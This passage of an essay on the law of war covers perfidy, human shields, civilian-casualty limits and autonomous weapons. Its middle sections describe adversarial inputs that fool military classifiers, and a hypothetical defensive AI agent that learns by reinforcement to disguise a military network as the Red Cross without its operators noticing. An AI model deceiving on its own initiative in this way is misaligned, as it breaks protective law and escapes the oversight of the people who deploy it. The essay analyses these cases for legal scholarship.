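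Article 39 forbids all use of neutral countries' flags and uniforms in a conflict. It forbids use of the enemy's uniform only during attacks, or to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations, and governments disagree about how much of the preparation for an attack this covers. Case Matrix Network cites the trial of Otto Skorzeny and others, whose soldiers wore American uniforms to carry out sabotage behind American lines in the Second World War. Prosecutors charged them with entering combat in disguise and treacherously firing on Americans, but the court acquitted them. The looser rule on enemy uniforms makes some sense, because a sentry who lets a man in his own army's uniform pass takes him for a comrade. If the sentry becomes more suspicious afterwards, the wounded and the surrendering do not suffer for it.

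Faking a surrender endangers people who had no part in it. In *Twenty seconds to comply*, the philosopher Sparrow (2015) points out that surrender saves the lives of both the soldiers who give up and the victors who would have died finishing the fight. But a soldier has to put down his rifle before he knows whether the enemy will shoot, and the enemy has to stop shooting before knowing whether he is sincere. Every fake makes both steps more dangerous. Similarly, in the earlier drone example, raising the threshold to stop disguised trucks left fifteen real medical vehicles without protection.

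### Iraq, 2003

US accounts of the 2003 invasion of Iraq describe both feigned surrender and feigned civilian status. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Saddam Hussein's Violations of the Geneva Convention*, Iraqi soldiers and militiamen waved a white flag on 23 March 2003 and then fired on the Americans who came to accept their surrender, killing 10 and injuring 40. The next day a Pentagon spokeswoman said that Iraqi forces were using white flags and civilian disguises to draw troops into ambushes. *Iraqi Regime*, published by the US military media service DVIDS, added that the Iraqi army had used the white flag the same way in the 1991 Gulf War.

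All of these accounts come from the American side, and the casualty figures in particular are wartime claims. Human Rights Watch, which criticised both sides, separately found that Iraqi forces had abused the red cross and red crescent and fought in civilian clothes. It is less clear what happened to Iraqis who really wanted to surrender. Garamone (2003), writing for the US military's press service in *Iraq Flouting Laws of War, Geneva Conventions*, predicted that troops would be reluctant to accept surrenders after such tricks, but did not report anyone being turned away.

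On 29 March 2003, a taxi stopped near an American checkpoint outside Najaf and the driver asked the soldiers for help. When four of them walked over, the car exploded and killed them (DW, *Suicide Attack Claims Four Soldiers*, 2003). The attackers wore civilian clothes, so the attack appears to meet all four elements of perfidy. Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, praised the bomber and awarded him two medals.

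On 30 March Human Rights Watch warned that soldiers who fear perfidy are more likely to fire on civilians and on enemies trying to surrender, even though doing so is unlawful. On 31 March soldiers at another checkpoint near Najaf fired on a van carrying about 13 civilians and killed seven women and children. PBS NewsHour's *Iraqi Civilian Casualties Result From Incidents At Checkpoints* (2003) reports that, according to US Central Command, the soldiers signalled to the driver to stop, fired warning shots and shot at the engine before firing into the vehicle.

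American officers said the soldiers had followed their rules of engagement. RFE/RL reported that the officers ultimately blamed the Iraqi government, because its fighters had posed as civilians. Human Rights Watch agreed that the disguises had put civilians at risk, but held that American troops still had to distinguish civilians from fighters. Nobody can know whether the soldiers would have spared the van if the taxi bombing had not happened, but PBS NewsHour (2003) linked the deaths of several Iraqi civilians at checkpoints that week to troops being on edge after it.

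### Colombia, 2008

On 2 July 2008 a team led by Colombian military intelligence landed in a white and orange helicopter and posed as an international aid group. The team persuaded guerrillas of the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) to hand over 15 hostages, including the former presidential candidate Ingrid Betancourt. One member wore a bib with the Red Cross emblem.

President Álvaro Uribe admitted this two weeks later and apologised to the ICRC. He said an officer had put the bib on against orders, in a state of "angst" at seeing so many guerrillas as the helicopter came in to land. The ICRC's *Colombia, Misuse of the Emblem*, a teaching case, reprints a CNN report that contradicts his account. A confidential military source had shown CNN photographs of the man wearing the bib and said they were taken moments before take-off. A video broadcast in August also showed a soldier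 wearing the emblem before the operation began. Human Rights Watch (2008) concluded that the misuse seemed deliberate from the start and called for an independent investigation. The ICRC also said the misuse appeared to be deliberate.

Either version describes an improper use of the emblem, which Additional Protocol II, the treaty for internal conflicts, also forbids. It is less certain that this was perfidy. The soldiers captured two guerrillas, whose lawyer said, according to Dawn, that they had been tricked by the emblem. If that is true, the capture was perfidious under the ICRC's view of the law but not under the American view.

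Lawyers and aid workers feared that armed groups would stop trusting the emblem, but the ICRC stayed in Colombia, as Swissinfo's *Red Cross to stay in Colombia* reported that month. Seven months later the FARC released six people in three operations and handed them to a team that included ICRC delegates, according to the ICRC's *Brazil* (2009). One of them, a former governor, flew out in a helicopter that ICRC (2009) said carried its logo. In 2012 the FARC released ten more captives in the same way.

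So a single, widely publicised fake did not destroy trust in the emblem. The FARC had time to think and could arrange each handover in advance with people it knew, whereas the soldiers at Najaf had a few seconds and knew nothing about the driver. A drone that encounters an unannounced vehicle is in much the same position as the soldiers.

### Whether anyone can betray a machine

In their Lieber Institute article, White, Kwik and Velenczei imagine a convoy on a contested highway at dusk. Its vehicles send humanitarian transponder codes, move like an evacuation and match entries in a protected registry. A surveillance system classifies the convoy as medical and recommends leaving it alone, and a second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the classification. No human looks at the convoy and believes it is medical. Minutes later, the crewless vehicles release armed drones that kill and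 injure the defenders.

Perfidy under Article 37 of Additional Protocol I involves inviting an adversary's "confidence" to lead him to "believe" that he is owed, or must give, legal protection. This wording is a problem when the adversary relies on software, which computes a score and compares it with a threshold. If only a mind can believe, then deceiving a machine is not perfidy, even when the deception kills people.

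Two of the three writers had earlier leaned towards that conclusion. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) preferred to read "adversary" as a human, because a machine merely executes its programming. He thought the case for perfidy was stronger if the trick led a human operator to call off a strike. In *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, Velenczei (2025) wrote that deceiving an autonomous system in the sense Article 37 requires was very hard, if not impossible.

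In their joint article, White, Kwik and Velenczei take the opposite view, which they call a functional reading. On this reading, the ban exists to keep protective signals reliable. A system counts as relying on a signal if the signal causes it to hold back as the law would require for a genuine medical convoy. The machine stands in for the people who deployed it, so deceiving the machine counts as deceiving them. The article limits this reading to cases in which humans deliberately design or use a system to exploit the other side's restraint and people come to harm.

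Their argument for this reading is the compliance paradox. If the law allowed armies to exploit a drone's respect for medical signals, its owners would have a reason to make it ignore those signals. The functional reading is meant to remove that reason.

This is a persuasive interpretation of the treaty's purpose, though a defendant could reply that criminal courts usually resolve doubts about the wording of an offence in favour of the accused. The argument about incentives is weaker. A commander who has lost twenty soldiers to a false convoy is in the same danger tomorrow whether or not lawyers call it perfidy. The law clearly covered the Iraqi white flags and the taxi at Najaf, because the victims were human, but it did not prevent them. A clear ban may discourage governments that care about their reputation, and it makes prosecution possible afterwards, but it does not make the drones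 harder to fool.

An army also can't lawfully resolve the paradox by telling its drones to ignore doubtful signals. Under Article 50 of the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. An enemy may therefore benefit from even an unconvincing disguise if it creates enough doubt.

The functional reading also leaves some cases out. If the armed drones had destroyed only unmanned launchers, no one would have died and Article 37 would not apply. Such cases will become more common as armies replace soldiers with machines. Article 38 fills part of this gap because a breach requires no victim, and it also covers the electronic signals that the Protocol reserves for medical transports. But it covers only recognised signs and signals, and a machine may respond to other things.

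### Inputs crafted to fool a classifier

In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90 percent certainty, even when they rotated it. They designed its surface pattern to exploit statistical associations the classifier had learned, but to a human it was still obviously a turtle. White, Kwik and Velenczei imagine a military equivalent, a broadcast of apparently random noise that an enemy's software identifies as a medical convoy.

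Kwik's article gives the fullest account of how the law applies to such inputs. They are lawful ruses by default, like smokescreens or radar jamming. But a person who plants one may count as attacking through the enemy's weapon, depending, in Kwik's view, mainly on what the person intends or can foresee. If so, he must verify the target, weigh the expected civilian harm and take precautions.

| Purpose of the input | Example | Does planting it count as an attack? |
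|---|---|---|
| Turn the weapon on its own side | A pattern that makes a drone mistake friendly tanks for enemy ones | Yes |
| Turn the weapon on civilians | Patterned bags, handed out at a market, that draw fire from a gun turret | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste the weapon's ammunition | Banners on buildings that a drone mistakes for military targets | Yes, if harm is foreseeable |
| Make the weapon less reliable in general | Corrupted training data | Only if harm is foreseeable, which it often isn't |
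| Make the weapon spare someone | A patch on a soldier's uniform | Usually not |

The Oslo Manual, an earlier set of expert guidelines, left responsibility with the weapon's owner if an adversary merely foresaw that its interference would make the weapon strike indiscriminately. Kwik shifts responsibility to the person who interferes, because the owner often can't notice the pattern in time. This seems right for the banners, since if they hang on inhabited buildings, the person who chose the buildings knows more about the danger than anyone on the owner's side. The owner must still test the weapon and watch for signs of tampering.

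The last row matters most for protective rules. A patch that keeps a drone from detecting a soldier resembles camouflage, but one that makes the drone label him a civilian or a Red Cross worker looks more like perfidy, at least if he then takes advantage of the false label to kill. Kwik thinks intent is easier to establish in the second case, because the soldier wants that particular label. But often he can't know which label the patch produces, because he sees only that the drone flies on.

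The distinction also depends on how the drone's designers defined its labels. Suppose a classifier labels objects as "tank", "truck", "ambulance" or "background". A pattern that gets a tank labeled "background" is camouflage, and one that gets it labeled "ambulance" imitates a protected object. If the only labels are "protected" and "not protected", any pattern that gets the tank spared does so by making the drone treat it as protected. The same paint could then be a lawful ruse against one army's drones and part of a perfidious attack against another's. An intent requirement softens this result, since a tank crew that doesn't know the labels can hardly intend to abuse one, but it also gives the crew a reason not to learn them.

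### Software that learns the trick by itself

White, Kwik and Velenczei exclude deceptions that no human planned. Kwik and Wiese's Lieber Institute article describes one such deception, in which a defensive agent disguises a military network as the Red Cross's. An agent might learn to do this by reinforcement, trying out actions and repeating those that work. Many defensive agents can already set up decoys, so this one would need no new abilities. Its operators might not notice the disguise, because they would see only that attacks had become rarer.

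Perfidy would be hard to establish, since the agent harms nobody and no human intended to betray anyone. But Kwik and Wiese argue that the operators' ignorance is no defence under Article 38, because improper use of the red cross emblem is a breach regardless of intent. It is also a breach if it deceives only the enemy's attack software. Article 38 forbids any improper use of the red cross, but only deliberate misuse of some other signs, including the flag of truce and the emblem of cultural property. An agent that posed as a museum on its own initiative would therefore be harder to fit under the rule.

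The agent is probably allowed to pose as an ordinary civilian network, since this is perfidy only if it leads to death, injury or capture. Lawyers disagree about whether it may pose as one of the enemy's networks. They also disagree about what counts as an emblem online, since the agent could copy a domain name, an internet address or patterns in traffic data without displaying a red cross.

Kwik and Wiese recommend that humans add supervised training to teach the agent which identities it must never imitate, though they admit that combining the two kinds of training is technically difficult. The danger also depends on whether attackers spare the Red Cross. If they do not, imitating it brings no advantage for the agent to learn from.

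### A weapon that can only abort

Galliott and Scholz addressed the objection about fakes in 2018, when they proposed the minimally-just weapon described earlier. Besides detecting symbols and signs of surrender, the weapon could store the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites.

Galliott and Scholz gave several answers to the objection that enemies would fake protected signs. Faking them is perfidy and therefore illegal, though they conceded that many fighters ignore the law. Commanders could check a suspicious emblem with the Red Cross, and a fake would show up as an anomaly. They could also use surveillance to look for the same trick elsewhere, and the weapon would keep a log for later review. The weapon also aborts only if the protected sign is unexpected. If planners already know that a militia has painted a red cross on its arms depot, they can approve the strike and the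 weapon will carry it out. Galliott and Scholz concluded that the moral case for such weapons "remains undiminished".

Suppose an air force plans 1,000 strikes, 20 of which would hit protected sites by mistake, and the veto prevents 18 of these. The enemy paints red crosses on 100 of the 980 lawful targets, and the weapons abort every time. After checking, commanders recognise 60 of the fakes and strike those targets later. The veto has saved 18 protected sites, delayed 60 lawful strikes and let 40 lawful targets escape, which is about 2.2 escaped targets for every site saved. If the enemy paints twice as many crosses and commanders recognise the same proportion, 80 targets escape, or about 4.4 for every site saved.

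The veto saves 18 sites in both cases, so Galliott and Scholz are right that fakes do not reduce the number of people it protects. But with fakes, the attacker gives up more strikes for the same protection. The benefit also lasts only while commanders leave the veto switched on. Because the weapon ignores signs that its planners expect, a commander who has lost patience could set it to expect red crosses throughout a district. That would undo the veto where fakes are common, including for any real clinic there.

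Targets that escape also differ in how much harm they can do. An arms depot with a false cross on its roof will still be there the next day, so the air force loses a missile and some time. The convoy in the highway example attacks minutes after the system spares it, so a log of the error can help only the next unit.

Checking emblems with the Red Cross is not fully reliable. The Protocol invites each side to notify the other of its medical units' locations but does not require it, and an unreported unit keeps its protection. An unlisted emblem may therefore belong to a real field hospital that has recently moved. Medical staff may also carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, and may post sentries, so the presence of guns does not prove that an emblem is fake. Commanders who treated every anomaly as a fake would wrongly deny protection to some of the people the weapon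 is meant to spare.

Galliott and Scholz also discussed patterns designed to fool the software. In one experiment, stickers on a stop sign made a classifier read it as a speed limit sign every time. Other researchers found that the stickers did not fool a detector, which must first locate the sign in the whole scene. Galliott and Scholz doubted that any pattern could defeat a detector at every distance, angle and light level, though they called for more research. The turtle fooled its classifier from many angles. Kwik reports that in 2019 the Chinese company Tencent used a pattern on a roadside screen to switch on the windscreen wipers of passing Teslas. Neither of these two tests involved a detector looking for emblems.

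The dispute matters less for faked protection than for real hospitals, since anyone who wants a weapon to detect a red cross can paint one. Galliott and Scholz mention that an enemy could add marks resembling ordinary weathering to a genuine emblem, so that people would still recognise it but the weapon would not. The weapon would then fail to veto a mistaken strike, and its owner would be blamed.

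Their reply is weakest for surrender, which no registry lists. In 2015, Sparrow thought it would probably be years or even decades before robots could recognise surrender reliably. His argument about computer vision is now dated, but he also pointed out that surrender is an intention, and that a machine has to tell sincere intentions from feigned ones. If soldiers raise their hands, wait for the drone to leave and start shooting again, the drone might recognise the trick afterwards. If they raise their hands a second time, it would need very strong evidence that they were faking again before attacking them.

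Drones that can't take prisoners make the problem of faked surrender worse. Sparrow argues that soldiers who sincerely surrender to a drone, with no troops nearby to take them into custody, may legitimately rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. Sincere and faked surrenders would then look the same in the log: soldiers raise their hands, the drone leaves, and there is gunfire later. Sparrow fears that armies would start to see every surrender to a machine as a trick.

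He also considered radio beacons that would signal surrender in a form machines could easily read. Aircraft, ships and tanks could carry them, but many insurgents could not afford them. Machines would still have to recognise raised hands and white flags unless beacons became the only valid way to surrender to them, in which case a soldier whose beacon had broken could not surrender to a machine at all. Someone who only wanted the drone to leave could also fake surrender with a beacon as easily as by raising his hands.

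## Human shields and thresholds the enemy knows

A militia that puts families on the roof of its arms depot is exploiting how its enemy decides whether to strike, rather than trying to fool a drone's sensors. A commander, or software acting for him, weighs the families' lives against the value of the depot. If the militia knows roughly how many civilian deaths he would accept, it can work out how many people to put on the roof.

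### What each side owes the shields

The modern ban on human shields dates from Article 28 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949. The Lieber Institute's *“Active” Human Shielding and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), by Michael Schmitt and Alex Hernandez, describes it as a response to the Second World War, when armies used civilians as shields in occupied territory. Article 28 covers only people in the hands of a foreign power. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I covers the whole civilian population, so a militia may not use its own neighbours as shields either. Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, but Schmitt and Hernandez consider the ban part of customary law in both civil wars and wars between states.

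Unlawful shielding requires intent. Fighters who store supplies in an apartment block because it is close to the front don't break the ban on human shields, even if families live upstairs. They break it if they choose the block in the hope that the families will keep bombers away, though the two cases look the same from the air.

An attacker keeps his legal duties even when the defender violates his own. Van Schaack (2017) explains in *Human Shields* that people whom fighters force or trick into serving as shields keep full civilian protection. The attacker may not aim at them and must take all feasible precautions to spare them. Under the rule of proportionality, he must also call off the strike if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. No treaty specifies how many deaths are excessive.

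Lawyers disagree about voluntary human shields, such as the peace activists who travelled to Iraq in 2003 to stand in the way of American and British attacks. Schmitt and Hernandez think that volunteers take a direct part in the fighting and so lose their protection, and the American and Israeli governments agree. Van Schaack regards the law as unsettled and would count every shield as a civilian unless there is irrefutable proof of willing participation. Her position is easier to apply, because a pilot can't see people's motives from a cockpit or through a drone's camera. Artz (2012), in *A Chink in the Armor*, mentions that civilians who gathered at Baghdad's palaces during the 1991 Gulf War were there partly for the food on offer.

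### Iraq, Bosnia and Gaza

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq detained hundreds of foreigners and held many of them at sites that American bombers were likely to attack. Schmitt, in an earlier article on shields, cites a Pentagon briefing on the practice. President George H. W. Bush warned Iraq that shields would not deter attacks on legitimate targets. Saddam Hussein released the hostages in December, a month before the bombing began, so Bush never had to decide whether to bomb sites where they were held.

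Bosnian Serb forces gained more from using human shields. In May 1995 they took 370 United Nations peacekeepers hostage and, as Artz recounts, tied them to bridge supports to deter NATO air strikes. By June the UN had withdrawn the troops guarding isolated weapons depots in the area to avoid exposing them to the same danger.

In the Gaza war of 2008–09, Israel accused Hamas of firing from inhabited buildings and of calling civilians to places that Israel had warned it was about to attack. Hamas answered that Israel had sealed off the territory and left it nowhere else to fight. *Human shields in modern armed conflicts* (Rubinstein and Roznai, 2011) reports both claims. The Israeli army released video clips in which it holds its fire while civilians stand on the roofs of suspected arms stores or militants use children as cover.

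In *The Paradox of Using Human Shields in War* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2014), Michael Gross concludes from the clips that shielding takes little effort and is remarkably effective. The clips are a poor sample, because the army published them to show its restraint and had no reason to include a strike that went ahead. But Gross's account of when shielding works doesn't depend on them. He argues that the attacker has to respect civilian immunity, the shields have to be numerous, and the target has to be fairly minor, so that both sides can see at once that a strike would be disproportionate. An arms depot is minor enough, since the attacker can usually find another one, but even a large crowd won't protect a missile launcher that is ready to fire.

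Gross also argues, against the law's absolute ban, that guerrillas may sometimes use human shields. This raises a paradox, because volunteers may lose their protection and become useless as shields, while people whom the guerrillas force onto a roof have not consented. He responds by treating shielding like military conscription, which a community can accept as a whole even though it coerces individuals. The guerrillas would need a just cause and real authority. They would also have to spread the danger fairly, protect minors, punish refusal only mildly and not use shields to provoke a massacre. The clips of children in Gaza fail these conditions, so Gross's permission would cover few real cases.

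### Israeli soldiers and Palestinian civilians

Israeli soldiers have also used human shields. During raids in the West Bank, they sent Palestinian residents ahead to a suspect's door to persuade him to surrender, or to get everyone else out of the house first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel’s Use of “Human Shields” Barred*, the army said this "early warning procedure" prevented bloodshed, and its rules required the resident's agreement.

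On 6 October 2005 Israel's Supreme Court declared the army's use of civilians as human shields illegal, making permanent a temporary injunction from 2002. Caspi's *Israeli high court bans use of 'human shields'* quotes Justice Aharon Barak calling the practice "cruel and barbaric". Barak wrote in the judgment, *Adalah Legal Center for Arab Minority Rights in Israel v. IDF* (2005), that the army could not rely on a resident's consent, because the two are too unequal for the resident to refuse freely.

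Soldiers still occasionally used Palestinians as shields after the ban, according to the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem. In 2010 a military court convicted two soldiers who, during the 2008–09 war, had made a boy open a bag they thought might contain a bomb. They received three-month suspended sentences and were demoted, according to the Institute for Middle East Understanding, a pro-Palestinian advocacy group.

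Reports of Israeli soldiers using Palestinians as human shields multiplied after October 2023. In May 2025 two soldiers told AP that commanders in Gaza knew of and tolerated the practice, and that some ordered it. Soldiers called it the "mosquito protocol". Anadolu's *Israel's use of Palestinians as human shields in Gaza widespread* relays a November 2026 Wall Street Journal report that units across the army had used Palestinians to search tunnels and buildings when they were short of drones and dogs. The army's directives forbid this. Haberler's *İsrail ordusu canlı kalkan için 16 soruşturma açtı, tek askeri yargılamadı* (2026) summarises a Haaretz report that the army has opened 16 investigations, ten in Gaza and six in the West Bank, but has put no soldier on trial.

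The law treats all of this as shielding, but only some of it exploits a protective rule. A neighbour who knocks on a suspect's door protects the soldiers behind him only if the suspect is reluctant to shoot the neighbour. A detainee who walks into a mined tunnel protects them even if nobody is reluctant to harm him, because the mine goes off whoever triggers it. Changing a protective rule would therefore not have helped the detainee.

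### Mosul, 2017

A human shield normally has to be visible to work, but in the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul, the Islamic State group (ISIS) began hiding civilians, according to the American-led coalition. Colonel Joe Scrocca, a coalition spokesman, said in The World's *ISIS has found a new, deadly use for human shields in Mosul* that fighters sneaked residents into buildings and then fired on Iraqi troops to attract an air strike. He thought they wanted to turn public opinion in the coalition's home countries against the campaign.

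Scrocca had an obvious interest in this explanation, but he was not its only source. Patrick Osgood, who covered Mosul for Iraq Oil Report through a network of informants, heard several accounts of fighters who confined people in houses and then shot at helicopters overhead. A year earlier, a senior American official had also told Military Times that ISIS was flying its black flag over residential buildings to invite strikes.

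On 17 March 2017, a building in the New Mosul district collapsed during a strike on a target next door. Osgood reported that ISIS had forced about 200 people into the building's cellar. Early accounts suggested the strike had set off a truck bomb. In the following weeks, the Pentagon counted 61 dead civilians, while the monitoring group Airwars put the toll at 230 or even 520.

An analysis in Just Security explains why hiding civilians differs from classic shielding. A visible crowd makes an attack harder to justify, so the attacker may call it off, but the attacker doesn't take hidden civilians into account until the bomb has fallen. Better detection would counter this tactic, because a sensor that found people in the cellar would give the attacker a reason to stop. It wouldn't help against a crowd on a roof, and ISIS could go back to displaying civilians if hiding them stopped working.

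The law requires an attacker to take feasible precautions, meaning those practically possible in the circumstances, but not to assume that every building is full of people. According to the Just Security analysis, commanders must take more precautions once they know that the enemy regularly uses the tactic. Flanagan (2021), in *A Changing Standard of Feasibility*, concludes that the coalition failed to do this. ISIS mined the exits from districts it still held and placed its fighters among the residents, first in west Mosul and then in Raqqa, Syria, yet the coalition did not change how it assessed strikes.

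### Numerical limits on expected deaths

Commanders can't easily apply the word "excessive" under time pressure, so the American military has used numerical limits. Planners estimate how many civilians a strike is likely to kill, and the officer in charge may approve it only if the estimate is within the limit. Military Times reported that the limit for some targets was as high as 26 in Iraq from 2007 and was nine in Afghanistan in 2010.

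The limits were very strict at first in the war against ISIS. Soon after bombing spread to Syria in September 2014, planners ruled out striking seven ISIS headquarters buildings in Raqqa because civilians were too close. The Pentagon began loosening the rules in the autumn of 2015, as Military Times revealed in April 2016. Officials described a sliding scale that depended on the target's value and location. The rules had previously allowed expected civilian deaths only in very limited cases, but now allowed up to ten in several areas. An area could be as small as a city block, and the permission could expire within hours. The commanding general could also approve strikes that he previously had to refer to a higher headquarters.

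An enemy who knows the limit on expected civilian deaths can work out how many civilians it needs to protect a target. One civilian whom the planners expect to die is enough to exceed a limit of zero, while a limit of ten requires eleven. A sliding scale, which permits more deaths for more important targets, produces the pattern that Gross described. If the limit is two deaths for an arms depot and twenty for a rocket launcher, a family of five can protect the depot, but the launcher's crew would need to gather a crowd.

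A commander can still strike a target that is over the limit if his superiors approve, and the riskiest strikes went to the White House. But seeking approval gives the enemy time, which may be enough for a moving target to escape. It can also change how the attack happens. The Just Security analysis describes a hypothetical commander under fire from a warehouse who needs distant approval to bomb it. He may send infantry instead, and more soldiers and civilians may die than in a strike. So a stricter limit doesn't always save lives, though a looser one leaves the decision to officers who have fewer sensors to look for civilians.

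### How many fighters hide

In *Human shields*, Humphreys (2026) models shielding as a game between rebels and a state. The rebels choose *r*, the share of their fighters who hide among civilians. The state then chooses *s*, the amount of force it uses in populated areas, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum).

Humphreys uses θ for how much the state minds the civilian harm from maximum force, measured on the same scale as the rebels' losses. If θ is 0.3, the state thinks that harm is worth inflicting only to kill more than 30 percent of all the rebels. He uses *k* for how well force finds its targets. If *k* is 0.6, maximum force kills 60 percent of the fighters who are hiding.

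An attack therefore gains the state *rks* and costs it θ*s*, which leaves

*s*(*rk* − θ)

This is positive only if *r* is greater than θ/*k*. Above that threshold the state uses maximum force, and otherwise it uses none. With θ = 0.3 and *k* = 0.6, the threshold is 0.5. Suppose there are 100 rebels, and those who stay away from civilians have a 40 percent chance of being killed.

| Fighters hiding | Does the state attack them? | Killed while hiding | Killed in the open | Total killed |
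|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 25 | No | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | No | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | Yes | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| 100 | Yes | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The rebels do best by hiding exactly half their fighters. The state does not attack, no civilians die, and shielding saves 20 rebels. The threat of an attack still keeps the other 50 in the open. If the state's weapons became more accurate and *k* rose to 0.75, only 40 would hide. If θ were at least as large as *k*, all 100 would hide.

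The civilians' safety depends on both sides knowing θ. Suppose the rebel commander sees a one in four chance that the state is harsher than it appears, with a θ of only 0.12. A harsh state would attack if more than 20 fighters hid among the civilians. If he hides 20, they are safe, but he loses 32 of the 80 left in the open. If he hides 50, he loses 20 in the open and has a one in four chance of losing another 30 in hiding, an average loss of 27.5. A commander who counts only his own losses will hide 50 as long as he puts the chance of a harsh state below 40 percent, and civilians die if the state turns out to be harsh.

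This example leaves out reputation, which matters a great deal in Humphreys's version. In that version, civilians don't know θ either, and the state wants them to think it values their lives. The harshest states attack anyway and reveal that they are harsh, while moderate ones hold back and can't be told apart. Concern for reputation restrains the state, but it also makes hiding more attractive. Humphreys also notes that the peaceful result depends on costs rising in proportion to force. If each further increase in force costs more than the last, some violence occurs even when everyone has full information.

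Software with a fixed limit would apply the same θ every time, so an enemy could learn it. This would bring the game closer to full information than any human commander could. In the model, that saves civilians from an enemy's miscalculation, but it also lets the enemy take all the protection the limit offers at no risk.

### Whether to give shields less weight

If the state cared less about civilians near fighters, fewer fighters would hide among them. Some lawyers want to use this effect to end shielding. In The Jerusalem Post's *Human shields*, Rubinstein and Roznai propose adjusting the proportionality test when shielding is part of a widespread or systematic policy, or when the shielded target is a clear and present danger. Any force needed to stop a rocket launcher from firing would then be proportionate, unless the attacker could have stopped it with less harm to civilians. They also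 want courts, governments and the press to hold the side using human shields to account.

Artz goes further and argues that armies must never let human shields stop them from reaching a target. Always holding back would reward shielding every time. Holding back only sometimes also encourages it, in her view, and she compares the militia to a gambler who soon quits a vending machine that takes his dollar and gives nothing, but can play a slot machine for hours because it pays out now and then. She does not mean that armies should always shoot, and they should still give warnings, choose precise weapons and take the other precautions.

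Humphreys's game supports this argument if the enemy knows the new policy and believes it. When θ falls from 0.3 to 0.15, the share of fighters in hiding falls from half to a quarter, and at zero nobody hides. The state can achieve this without killing any civilians.

Three things can upset that result. The first is disbelief, which is likely just after a change of policy. If the state lowers θ to 0.12 and the rebels think it is probably bluffing, they will hide 50 fighters as before, and the state will attack. Artz expects a similar effect, which she calls an "extinction burst". Just as people press a broken lift button harder before giving up, militias would at first use more shields, and perhaps more children. She thinks armies must endure this period, but she doesn't estimate how long it would last or how many civilians would die. She also warns that a single retreat would reinforce the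 use of shields, so every army would have to hold firm. Humphreys conjectures that if killing civilians did less political damage to the state, fighters would mingle less with civilians under full information, while under uncertainty each type of state would use more violence.

The second is desperation. Suppose fighters in the open have an 80 percent chance of dying instead of 40. Even if θ is zero and the state attacks with maximum force, 100 rebels would lose 60 men if they hid and 80 if they fought in the open. They will hide anyway unless they care a great deal about the civilians. The formula θ/*k* leaves out this possibility. Militias that face a much stronger air force are often in this position, and Hamas's answer about Gaza amounts to a claim that it was too.

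Finally, some groups benefit when the shields die. Rubinstein and Roznai themselves point out that shielding helps a group in two ways. Either the attacker holds back, or pictures of dead civilians weaken the attacker's support. Discounting the shields removes only the first benefit and may increase the second. Humphreys finds that rebels deliberately draw fire only under narrow conditions. They must care more about their reputation than the state does and already be fairly popular, and civilians must not assume that if one side is humane the other is not. ISIS in Mosul doesn't fit the model well because, by Scrocca's account, the audience it wanted to reach was abroad.

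Where armies use numerical limits, the enemy can also defeat a partial discount by using more shields. If the limit is ten and each shield counts as half a civilian, the enemy needs 21 shields instead of 11 to exceed it, and a militia in a crowded city can find that many. Artz is therefore more consistent than Rubinstein and Roznai, because only a discount to zero makes the number of shields irrelevant. But a discount to zero also abolishes proportionality wherever an attacker believes he faces shields. Artz tries to avoid this conclusion by arguing that the safety of all future civilians is a military advantage large enough to outweigh the deaths in any single strike. If that advantage outweighs the deaths in every strike, however, the proportionality test can never prohibit one.

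Van Schaack rejects this on legal grounds. The advantage has to come from the particular attack, so an army may not count the benefit of winning the war or of ending the enemy's crimes. Artz relies on the words "overall" advantage and "clearly" excessive harm in the statute of the International Criminal Court. Van Schaack answers that those words concern criminal liability, and that even the overall advantage does not include those benefits. Killing human shields to teach their captors a lesson would also resemble a reprisal against civilians, which Additional Protocol I prohibits. One side's crime can add to its own guilt, but it does not reduce the other side's legal obligations.

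She compares human shields to bad weather, an obstacle that a lawful army has to work around. The comparison is weak in one respect, because an army's restraint can encourage the use of shields but doesn't affect the weather. But she is right that the drafters of the treaties knowingly chose to hamper the attacker rather than sacrifice the shields.

There is very little quantitative evidence on whether discounting would reduce shielding. Artz takes her principle from research on conditioning, not from data on wars. Humphreys has not yet tested his game, and he warns that mingling and violence influence each other, so a simple correlation between them would be hard to interpret. Even the death counts are uncertain, as those for 17 March show. By April 2016 the Pentagon had acknowledged 26 civilians killed or wounded by more than 40,000 bombs, and a senior official told Military Times that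 the true number was almost certainly higher. The number of strikes that shields prevented matters most for deterrence, but it is even harder to find because outsiders have no way to count cancelled strikes.

On Gross's account, human shields protect depots and minor headquarters but not a launcher that is about to fire, which armies can already attack under existing rules. This suggests that a discount would mainly lead to more strikes on the least important targets, and those strikes would kill just as many people.

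### Accusations that excuse

If a rule gives less weight to the lives of human shields than to those of other civilians, an attacker gains by calling civilians shields. He can apply the label even after a strike, when the people killed can't dispute it.

The end of Sri Lanka's civil war in 2009 shows how this works even when the accusation is partly true. As many as 40,000 civilians may have died in the last weeks, as government forces closed in on the Tamil Tigers. UN investigators found that the Tigers had used civilians as a human buffer, and that the government had shelled hospitals, food queues and the zones where it had told civilians to take refuge. The government blamed the Tigers for the deaths.

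Van Schaack examines legal opinions, supposedly written for the government by foreign experts, that appeared on Sri Lankan websites. Nobody has authenticated them. According to one, even if 40,000 people died, the offensive was a success because it saved more than 295,000. Another describes strikes on targets with human shields as "a form of positive punishment designed to end the unwanted behavior", which is very close to Artz's reasoning. According to the opinions, the government could ignore or discount the shields because nobody could tell who had volunteered. But the law requires an attacker in doubt to presume that people are civilians.

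Gordon and Perugini find the same danger in the campaign for Mosul. On 24 October 2016 Pope Francis expressed concern about more than 200 men and boys whom ISIS was using as shields. The next day Donald Trump told an election rally that there were "human shields all over the place". The reports had a basis in fact, but Gordon and Perugini argue that such an accusation can excuse civilian deaths, because it puts the blame on the defender before anyone has examined the strike. A family can be labelled human shields just for living near the front.

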